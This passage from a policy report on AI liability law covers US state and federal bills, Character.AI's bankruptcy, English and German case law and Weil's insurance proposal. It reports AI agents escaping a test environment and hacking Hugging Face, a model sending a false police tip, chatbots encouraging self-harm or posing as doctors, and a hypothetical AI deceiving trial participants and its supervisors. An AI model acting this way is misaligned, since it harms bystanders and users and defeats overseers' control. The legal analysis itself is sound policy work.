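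The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a similar bill, would go further than ordinary product liability. According to its official synopsis, it would make a provider liable for any injury that its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. If courts read this literally, claimants would not have to prove a defect, and a provider would save money from any alignment work that prevented injuries, even work that courts could not see. The provider would be liable even if it had not supplied the chatbot directly to the user, which could matter to a developer whose chatbot reaches people through another company's app. The bill protects only users, so if a chatbot encouraged someone to attack a neighbour, the neighbour would have to rely on other law.

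NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators in May that the bill's main error was classifying AI systems as products, and that the state's fraud and negligence laws were already adequate. Negligence law applies to chatbots, but people who suffer distress without physical injury often cannot recover damages under it.

Hanson (2026) reports in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* that, by April, 25 states were considering laws that would expose chatbot companies to civil suits, and three had passed some protection. California's statute, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to follow a protocol for suicidal users, among other duties. Someone injured by a violation can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, so a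 developer that only supplies the underlying model may have none.

State attorneys general have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky was the first, in January 2026, accusing Character.AI of leading children to harm themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the chatbot, any penalty would fall directly on the developer.

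### A chatbot company that could not pay

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The company told the court that it could not support the business because of its high costs, together with possible liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The case is therefore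 poor evidence that liability drives AI companies out of business.

Character.ai's bankruptcy is better evidence of how little a victim might collect. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the models at a December auction with a bid of just over $32 million. Only $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

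Suppose the two deals yield $52 million, existing debts are $50 million and families later win another $100 million. If all the creditors shared equally, each would receive about 35 cents on the dollar, before bankruptcy costs. The families could not normally recover the rest from the new owner. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company is seeking to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

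Character.AI had raised $150 million by the time Setzer began to use the app in 2023, but it was bankrupt within a month after the lawsuit over his death closed. A company that had plenty to lose when it designed a product can thus have almost nothing left when a court rules. By August 2026, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and a firm in that position has little financial reason to worry about lawsuits that will take years.

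Character.AI also weakened the link between liability and the developer when, to save money, it stopped building its own foundation models and adapted open-weight ones instead. If one of those models harms a user, the company that originally trained it may have had no contract with Character.AI and no control over the changes. Garcia could point to Character.AI's close ties with Google. Nobody knows whether an American court would hold the developer of an open-weight model liable without such ties.

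The sale will not include the accounts or data of users under 18. This could protect teenagers, but it also resembles DuPont's decision to leave the implant market, because the new owner avoids the riskiest customers without necessarily making the model safer.

### When are sector rules worth having?

Compulsory insurance is the strongest practical argument for sector rules, and it works best for cars. The state already registers cars, the police can check whether they are insured, and insurers have decades of claims to learn from. No one keeps a similar register of what people do with a general-purpose model. A legislature could require companion chatbot companies to carry insurance, which would give families someone solvent to claim from. Before setting a premium, an insurer would also want to know how the chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers. But some insurers already exclude AI from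 general business policies, so requiring insurance might keep small companies out of the market until insurers learned to price the risk.

Sector rules also allow clearer definitions. The British Act says a car is driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A court can apply that definition more easily than a phrase such as "high-risk AI system", which has to cover both cars and credit scoring.

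Expertise is a weaker argument for sector-specific liability, because a general liability rule can use it too. The new EU directive, for example, presumes that a product is defective if it breaks the safety rules of its field. Transport and medical regulators do know far more about their fields than a general AI agency could, and Pennsylvania has set up a 12-member task force to examine whether companion chatbots are practising professions without a licence.

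Even a clear definition creates disputes over borderline cases. A carmaker that tells drivers to keep watching the road stays outside the British Act, even if its software does almost all the driving. If the software makes a sudden mistake that an attentive driver could not correct and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has no claim against the insurer under the Act and has to prove a defect instead. Carmakers therefore have some influence over which rule applies to them. Germany avoids this problem because its rule covers every motor vehicle, whether a person or software is driving.

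General-purpose models make it harder to tell which sector's rules apply. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI because a chatbot had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). It is unclear whether a statute on medical AI or one on companion chatbots should govern such a conversation. A third kind of law, proposed in a New York bill, would make owners liable when their chatbots give advice reserved for licensed professionals, as Keckley (2026) reports in *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators*. Although these laws could overlap in a single conversation, none of them covers a company whose computers an AI agent attacks.

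Sector rules tend to place liability on the party closest to the victim, and this is their most important feature for alignment. It does little damage in the car market, where insurers can pay, compare products and sue a carmaker over repeated faults. Hospitals can do some of this, although they will not pay for errors that a careful doctor would miss. A chatbot start-up may be unable to pay, and its teenage users cannot judge which model is safer. Sector rules that stop at the deployer thus work best where the developer already has commercial reasons to improve its model. A chatbot law that covered only the operator would have left Character.AI's victims with a share of whatever the auction raised, and would have given the makers of the open-weight models no reason to change them.

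## Is general tort law enough without an AI statute?

General tort law is already horizontal because it applies to everyone, whatever tool they use. Some lawyers and politicians think that it is enough and that courts should work out case by case how existing rules apply to AI. The effect of this approach on alignment depends on how much of AI's harm the rules make developers pay for, and on whether developers expect to pay when they decide how much to test.

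### The argument that the tool should not matter

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, an essay for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2025) argues that the law should be based on the harm rather than on what caused it. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Lyons objects to Colorado's AI Act, which puts duties on firms that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and to New York City's requirement that employers audit AI hiring tools every year. He prefers Utah's approach, under which a firm cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI.

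Lyons's best argument is that special liability for AI can protect a more harmful alternative. Suppose each hiring decision by a manager causes expected harm of 10, and each decision by an AI tool causes 6. If employers have to pay for the tool's mistakes but rarely for the manager's, they have a reason to keep the manager. This is a good argument for holding employers equally liable for both kinds of mistake. It has little bearing on developers' liability, because the laws Lyons criticises mainly concern firms that use AI.

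Dickinson makes the same case using the history of the passenger lift. Early courts applied ordinary negligence law to lifts. They expected sound materials and reasonable care, and did not accept industry custom as a complete defence. Legislatures then added detailed statutes, some of them absurd. New York barred women from operating lifts before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

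However, Dickinson's own footnotes show that some of the special statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are hard to object to. They also cite an 1895 case in which Wisconsin's highest court rejected an injured person's claim against a lift manufacturer because the two had no contract. General law gave lift makers little reason to protect passengers until courts dropped the contract requirement, which New York's highest court did in *MacPherson* in 1916.

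### What English law would do

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) concludes that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special regime. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the statement. It does not bind courts, but they have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

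Contracts would settle most disputes between firms in the supply chain, and negligence law would cover most other cases. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the statement, says that under these rules a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of an application with one narrow purpose. He says the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that nobody tested properly.

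This makes sense when the deployer is better placed to test. A hospital that lets staff calculate doses with a general chatbot without testing its accuracy should expect to pay for the errors. But if those errors occur because the chatbot presents guesses as facts, its developer could have fixed the problem for every user at once. English negligence law would give the developer less reason to do so than it gives the maker of a specialised dosing tool.

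The taskforce treats misuse by criminals differently from harm that an AI system causes on its own. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains criminal misuse with the taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, which knows that some people will misuse its knives but generally is not liable when a criminal stabs someone. An AI developer is in a similar position unless its system was obviously dangerous, or it could have stopped the misuse and should have. The more general the model, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

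For autonomous acts, however, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, liability would depend largely on how autonomous the system was and how closely people supervised it. That gives developers a reason to find out what their agents do unsupervised. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, developers would find it harder to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable.

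Two additions to the final statement would help claimants. Hospitals owe patients a duty that they cannot delegate, so a hospital would probably be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it had chosen and used the tool carefully. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) also describes a more generous test for causation. If several firms each broke a duty of care and contributed to one injury, the claimant may only have to show that a firm's breach contributed materially, not that the breach was necessary for the injury to happen. English courts already apply this test in some industrial disease cases, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not apply it to AI.

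Product liability is the main gap. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a smart fridge, which the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may cover, whereas AI sold purely as software probably falls outside the Act. The taskforce can truthfully say that English law has an answer for every case, but where there is no defective physical product, contract or person at fault, that answer leaves the victim to bear the loss. Strict liability would make developers pay for that harm. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software.

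### A German court and Google's summaries

A dispute in Munich shows that a court can sometimes apply old law to AI quickly. In January 2026, a Google search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI-written summary that began by saying the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Google's AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. When the publisher and a related firm complained, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form. According to the two companies, a similar summary was still appearing eight days later.

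On 28 May, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims in its AI summaries, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order (LG München I, 2026). The court relied on a company's general right to protect its reputation, not on an AI law. German courts had previously treated search engines as indirect contributors to what other websites publish, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The Munich judges held that AI summaries were Google's own statements, so this limit on liability did not apply.

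The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. The summary made claims that appeared on none of the pages it linked to, and only Google was in a position to check it against those pages. The owners of the pages had said nothing false about the publishers, so the publishers could not sue them and would have had no remedy without a claim against Google. Google argued that users could follow the links and check the claims. The court replied that the summary made sense on its own and contained no indication that it might be unreliable.

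The order gives Google little reason to improve its model, because Google could comply by blocking certain statements about two companies. The principle behind the order could have a much larger effect. If Google were liable for every damaging falsehood, training the model to stay closer to its sources might cost less than handling complaints one by one. The start-up Oumi found that 91% of the summaries it tested were correct, but that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones.

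It is too early to call that principle settled. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on it, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin judges thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites. Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The Hamm case may also let Germany's Federal Court of Justice decide a related point.

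The Munich case was also easy in one respect, because Google both developed the AI and published what it wrote. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, approves of both decisions and argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. That rule would be simple for victims, but on its own it would make only the deployer liable. Neither decision settles when a developer has to pay for harm its model causes in another firm's product.

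American courts would also have to apply existing statutes that protect companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet services from liability for information provided by others. Schneier thinks that an AI system that rewrites its sources is exercising its own editorial judgement. If courts disagreed, Section 230 would still protect companies from liability for AI summaries unless the law was changed.

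### Has the Trump administration changed its mind?

The White House published a framework for federal AI law on 20 March 2026. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, it asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits, and said developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The administration sounded much keener on liability by September, when the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was making creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

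The two positions are consistent if Bessent meant only existing law. Negligence law does not usually hold a developer liable for a criminal's misuse of its model, so an administration can oppose liability for misuse and still want developers to be liable for harm caused by their own carelessness. When an agent breaks into a computer without being instructed to, no third party has misused it. The English taskforce made a similar distinction between misuse and autonomous acts.

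They fit less well as a plan for safety. Taken literally, Bessent's words describe strict liability, which goes well beyond existing American law. If he meant existing law, a developer that took reasonable care would pay nothing for the harm it still caused, and would pay little for careless acts that victims could not prove. In March the administration treated liability mainly as a cost to keep down, but by September it was relying on liability in place of regulation. Liability can serve that purpose only if developers expect to pay for most of the harm they could prevent.

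On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened unspecified consequences, but Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to support such threats.

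### Where existing law falls short

The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The warning seems too strong for tort law as a whole, since a victim could still sue the developer for negligence. But it is right for cases where the developer took reasonable care and its agent attacked someone anyway.

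Negligence claims are hard to win too. According to an essay in the magazine Noema, developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. If a developer did all the usual testing and someone then bypassed its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Dickinson's lift cases suggest this is slightly too pessimistic, because courts can find a whole industry's customs careless. But claimants would still have to identify the missing precaution and prove it would have worked, which is difficult in a field where the developers employ most of the experts.

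American courts have also not resolved whether software is a product, so a claimant may have to prove carelessness even when a model is plainly defective. Few cases have reached a judgment that could answer such questions, and defendants can prevent one by settling, as happened in the lawsuit over Character.AI. Developers may replace a model several times before a court issues a final ruling on how carefully they should have tested the first version.

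Uncertain liability still gives a developer some reason to take care, because it might have to pay. In the earlier model of alignment spending, suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that courts will make it pay for all the harm, and that otherwise it will pay nothing. It then spends 4, the same as if it were certain to pay for a quarter of the harm, although the best level is 9. Waiting for case law therefore leaves spending too low in the meantime, even if the courts eventually reach the right answer.

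A legislature could fix some of these problems without a law specific to AI, for example by declaring that all software is a product, as the EU has done. Dickinson accepts that legal change is sometimes necessary but wants it to be rare, modest and general, and this change would arguably qualify. Making developers pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care would be a much bigger step. American courts have usually reserved that kind of liability for activities such as blasting.

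### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act is the main American attempt to write a horizontal liability rule for AI into statute. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would class every AI system as a product and create a claim in federal court. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill would give companies a reason to make AI safe without prescribing how they develop it.

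Under the U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025), a claimant could sue a developer on four grounds, all of which require proof that the developer's failure or a defect caused the harm.

| Ground | What else the claimant must prove | Standard in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | Lack of reasonable care and, usually, that a reasonable alternative design existed | Negligence |
| Poor instructions or warnings | Lack of reasonable care, and a risk the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Negligence |
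| Broken express warranty | The product did not match what the developer said about it | Strict, but only for promises the developer chose to make |
| Defective condition | A defect made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | Strict for faulty copies, unclear for faulty designs |

The fourth ground takes its language from section 402A of the 1965 *Restatement*, so it would apply no matter how careful the developer had been. But nearly all claims over AI models would concern their design, and the bill is ambiguous about design claims. It requires proof of an alternative design when a claimant alleges that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design". That wording resembles the fourth ground, but the clause refers back to the first.

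If courts applied the requirement only to the first ground, a claimant could win on the fourth by showing that a model was unreasonably dangerous, without describing a better one. The developer could then save money by doing alignment research, even if no court ever saw it. If courts applied the requirement to every design claim, the fourth ground would add little to the first, and most of the bill would in effect impose negligence liability. American courts mostly moved towards the second approach when they interpreted section 402A, so that outcome is more likely here.

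Claimants would not have to prove an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". This exception could matter for powerful agents, because claimants might use it to argue that a developer should not have released a certain kind of agent at all. American product liability law has almost never allowed that argument, and judges would probably apply the exception only in extreme cases.

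The bill would also let a jury infer a defect without identifying it, much as the jury in *Escola* could infer negligence from an exploding bottle. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and must not have been caused solely by something else. A car swerving into a wall on an empty road would probably qualify, but a single wrong dose might not, because even good models make occasional mistakes. The new EU directive goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, while an American jury could decline to infer one. The American rule also requires the defect to have existed when the developer sold or distributed the product, which may be awkward to apply to a model that changes every few weeks.

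A product that violated a safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. Complying with the law would help a developer's defence but would not guarantee that it succeeded. Developers would therefore still have a reason to do more than regulators required, which a safe harbour would remove.

Under the bill, deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A start-up that retrained an open-weight model for its chatbot might well count as having substantially modified it. The original developer would avoid liability on the fourth ground only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. The bill would not make a hospital liable merely for using a model as intended, but patients could still sue the hospital for malpractice under state law.

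If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay instead. This reverses Hay and Spier's remedy, in which the user pays first and the manufacturer covers the rest. The firm that trained the model would pay first, and deployers would have a reason to avoid models whose makers cannot pay. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits before offering a product in the country. The bill would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, so developers could no longer rely on the sweeping disclaimers many now use.

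The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of who can sue does not mention companies. A company hacked by an AI agent might therefore have to rely on other law, as it would under the EU directive.

The Act would override state law only where the two conflicted. States could pass stronger protections, so developers would still have to take account of the stricter states' laws.

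### Three federal drafts

Three drafts from 2026 address liability and would also replace some state AI laws. By early December, Congress had not passed any of them or the AI LEAD Act, which will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

| Proposal | New claims for victims | Effect on state law | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Negligence, warranty and defect | Displaces only conflicting law; states may go further | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
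| Trump America AI Act (March 2026) | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | Displaces some AI laws; keeps generally applicable law | Discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | None | Displaces laws on model development for three years; keeps common-law claims | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (September 2026) | Unclear | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation, with no published text by mid-September |

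Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted the Trump America AI Act. Its liability provisions, including those on deployers and unfair contract terms, closely follow the AI LEAD Act. They cover financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical harm, so they would allow claims by many victims whom negligence law leaves out. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

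Blackburn presented her draft as a single federal rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg point out that it preserves any "generally applicable law", including common law and sectoral rules. They expect many state laws on AI to survive. Developers would then face a new federal claim in addition to most of the existing ones. That is in tension with the White House's request, made two days after the draft's release, to avoid open-ended liability.

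The Great American AI Act is the regulatory draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan. It would stop states from specifically regulating how developers build models, but Trahan's office says it would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims. It comes the closest of the three to leaving liability to general tort law. But it might block a state statute that made developers strictly liable for AI, because such a statute would be neither common law nor a law that applies to everyone. Trahan's October draft, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, which suggests that she now wants more than the claims her earlier draft would preserve.

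Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating the third draft. According to Stan, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block an unsafe release, subject to a challenge in court. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether a victim could sue over a breach of that duty. If the government alone could enforce the duty, it would be a form of regulation, even though it borrows a term from negligence law.

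The Senate bill's wording on state law could matter more than the duty it creates. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked patients' lawsuits. If the bill overrode state AI laws in similar terms, courts might read it to bar ordinary tort claims over advanced models too. A developer would then have a federal duty to prevent catastrophes but might owe nothing for a wrong dose or a teenager's death. It would have less reason to spend on everyday alignment than if Congress had passed no statute.

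## Who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger or causes a catastrophe?

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and ran on models it was still testing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside companies or government websites.

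Hugging Face was a bystander, OpenAI had not released the models, and no sector's rules covered the attack. That left a negligence claim, in which Hugging Face would have had to show how a reasonable developer stops agents from escaping during a test, and few people outside the leading developers know enough to say how.

A victim also has to find out whose agents attacked it. OpenAI identified its own agents, but a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a financial incentive to keep quiet. Stricter liability strengthens that incentive, so it works better if developers also have a duty to report incidents.

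The attack also came from a test, and liability is supposed to encourage testing. A rule for agents needs to cover harm both during tests and after release. If developers had to pay only for harm during tests, they would have a reason to test less, and if they had to pay only for harm after release, they would have too little reason to contain their tests.

### The bills that followed

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed regulating companies through security standards, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). Two other proposals concern liability, and they differ mainly in how they treat a developer who has been careful.

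Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause, Stanciuc reports. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act a week earlier. Hawley first described it as a bill about recklessness, in which companies would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The provisions listed in a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, are harder on developers than that. A developer would be liable if two things were true:

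- It failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking.
- It knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The bill would add these rules to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Both groups could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. The Act already lets companies sue hackers for some losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position could probably sue under the amended version.

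This is a negligence rule for developers. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of ending in an attack that does $50 million of damage, and reasonable containment lowers the chance to 1%. That leaves $500,000 in expected damage. A further precaution that costs $200,000 and halves the remaining risk would prevent $250,000 of that, so it is worth taking. Only the CLAIM Act would give the developer a financial reason to take it.

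Without the words "should have known", only actual knowledge would count, and a developer could protect itself by never testing whether its agents could hack. Under the rule as drafted, ignorance would be a poor defence for the maker of a frontier model, since everyone in the industry knows what such models can do. A court would find it harder to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Security teams use hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems, so training those skills out of a model would make it less useful for defence.

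The bill's criminal penalties could deter executives when the threat of damages would not. Murphy said executives might go to prison if their products caused damage. An executive of a nearly bankrupt company has little to fear from a lawsuit against it but as much to fear from prison as anyone else. However, the penalties would depend on the same test of reasonable safeguards, so they too would mostly encourage precautions that a prosecutor or a court could check.

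Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already apply to AI companies, because common law adapts to new situations. But he too thought the need to prove intent could limit criminal law.

Ohm therefore wanted new law as well. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested a right to sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, with strict liability when an attack causes serious injury or death. If agents shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family would not have to prove that the developer or deployer was careless. Strict liability would not have helped Hugging Face, because it would apply only to attacks that seriously injure or kill someone.

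Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". The commitments include controls and audits, but a stranger harmed by an agent cannot collect damages under a moral obligation.

Sam Altman's suggested framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks would also apply to OpenAI's main competitors, so its cost would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage against them. Its effect on safety would depend on its terms. The nuclear industry's framework made reactor owners strictly liable but capped their liability, and a framework for AI could give developers protection worth more than it charged them.

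### Rules defined by capability or harm

Trahan's draft applies to one kind of system (agents), the Hawley-Murphy bill to one kind of harm (hacking), and Altman's suggestion to one capability. These proposals are alternatives to both horizontal and sector-specific liability, because each covers only part of what AI does but none is limited to a field such as medicine or transport. A developer therefore cannot escape such a rule by refusing to serve a particular industry.

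A rule can also be limited to harm above a certain size. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the strict liability model bill, counts any of these as a catastrophe:

- At least 100 deaths.
- Substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people.
- More than $1 billion of damage to property within 12 months.
- Significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

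The bill declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models are abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Liability does not depend on release, so the bill seems to cover internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been too small for the bill to cover.

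The bill adds up all deaths and injuries caused by one developer's models over any 12 months, so medication errors scattered across thousands of hospitals could together count as a catastrophe. If damages were $10 million per death, a developer whose models killed 99 people in a year would owe nothing under the bill, but one more death would make it liable for $1 billion. The bill would therefore give a developer that expected about 20 deaths a year no reason to reduce them to 10. The bill preserves all other claims, so that incentive would have to come from ordinary negligence and product liability law.

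If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each could be required to pay the full damages and then recover shares from the others. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Any contract clause requiring customers to cover a developer's liability would be void. But the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, so a developer's liability could far exceed its assets.

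| Proposal | What it covers | Standard for developers | Other parties liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm caused by AI agents | Strict liability | Unclear |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | Negligence, with criminal penalties | Operators who knew of the danger |
| Ohm's suggestion | Serious injury or death from AI cyberattacks | Strict liability | Deployers |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Catastrophes caused by frontier models | Strict liability | None under the bill |

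### Weil's proposal

A developer that could cause $1 trillion of harm cannot pay for it, whatever the standard of liability. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for rogue agents, has proposed a way to make developers take account of such harm anyway. He wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) in response to three researchers who thought that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived.

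The first part of Weil's plan is strict liability. AI developers put strangers at risk without paying for it. Economists usually recommend a tax in such cases, and a tax works for carbon because each tonne does roughly the same damage. But nobody can say in advance how much risk a particular decision by an AI developer adds. Once an AI system has harmed someone, it is often possible to trace the harm to the companies responsible, so Weil would make them pay at that point. If AI also brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, he would rather subsidise those directly than excuse developers from paying for harm.

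The second part is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover for an ordinary chatbot and $50 billion for a model that could break into networks on its own. If an insurer thought there was a 0.2% chance each year of paying the full amount on either policy, it would have to charge at least $2 million a year for the first and $100 million for the second. A developer that convinced the insurer it had halved the risk of the second model would save $50 million a year, before any accident happened. A developer that could neither find insurance nor raise enough capital to replace it could not deploy the model.

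This would also deal with companies that, like Character.AI, run out of money before victims can collect. Weil would require the insurance at deployment, but to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the requirement would have to begin earlier, when a developer starts testing a dangerous model.

No insurer can cover every catastrophe, so the third part of the plan uses punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally for malice or recklessness. Weil would also use them for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters.

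His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the developer pays each participant another $20 million, before any catastrophe happens and while it still has the money.

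That calculation makes the developer take full account of the risk only if the near miss is certain to happen. If the system had just a 10% chance of failing in a small, revealing way, the developer would expect before deployment to pay only $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference.

Awards of either size would face obstacles in American law. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil suggests. But courts also hold that the Constitution limits punitive damages when they are a high multiple of ordinary damages, and a statute cannot remove that limit. The multiple in Weil's example is 200, though he notes that some precedents allow high multiples. Some states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, and their legislatures would have to change that rule if they wanted insurance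 to support this part of the plan.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If a jury in a case like Hugging Face's thought the agents had created a one in 10,000 risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the award would be $100 million. If it thought the risk was one in 1,000, the award would be $1 billion, and experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil admits that this is hard, but replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and must make it before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can correct a bad estimate for the whole industry, while a jury sets damages for only one defendant.

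### Hiding the warning signs

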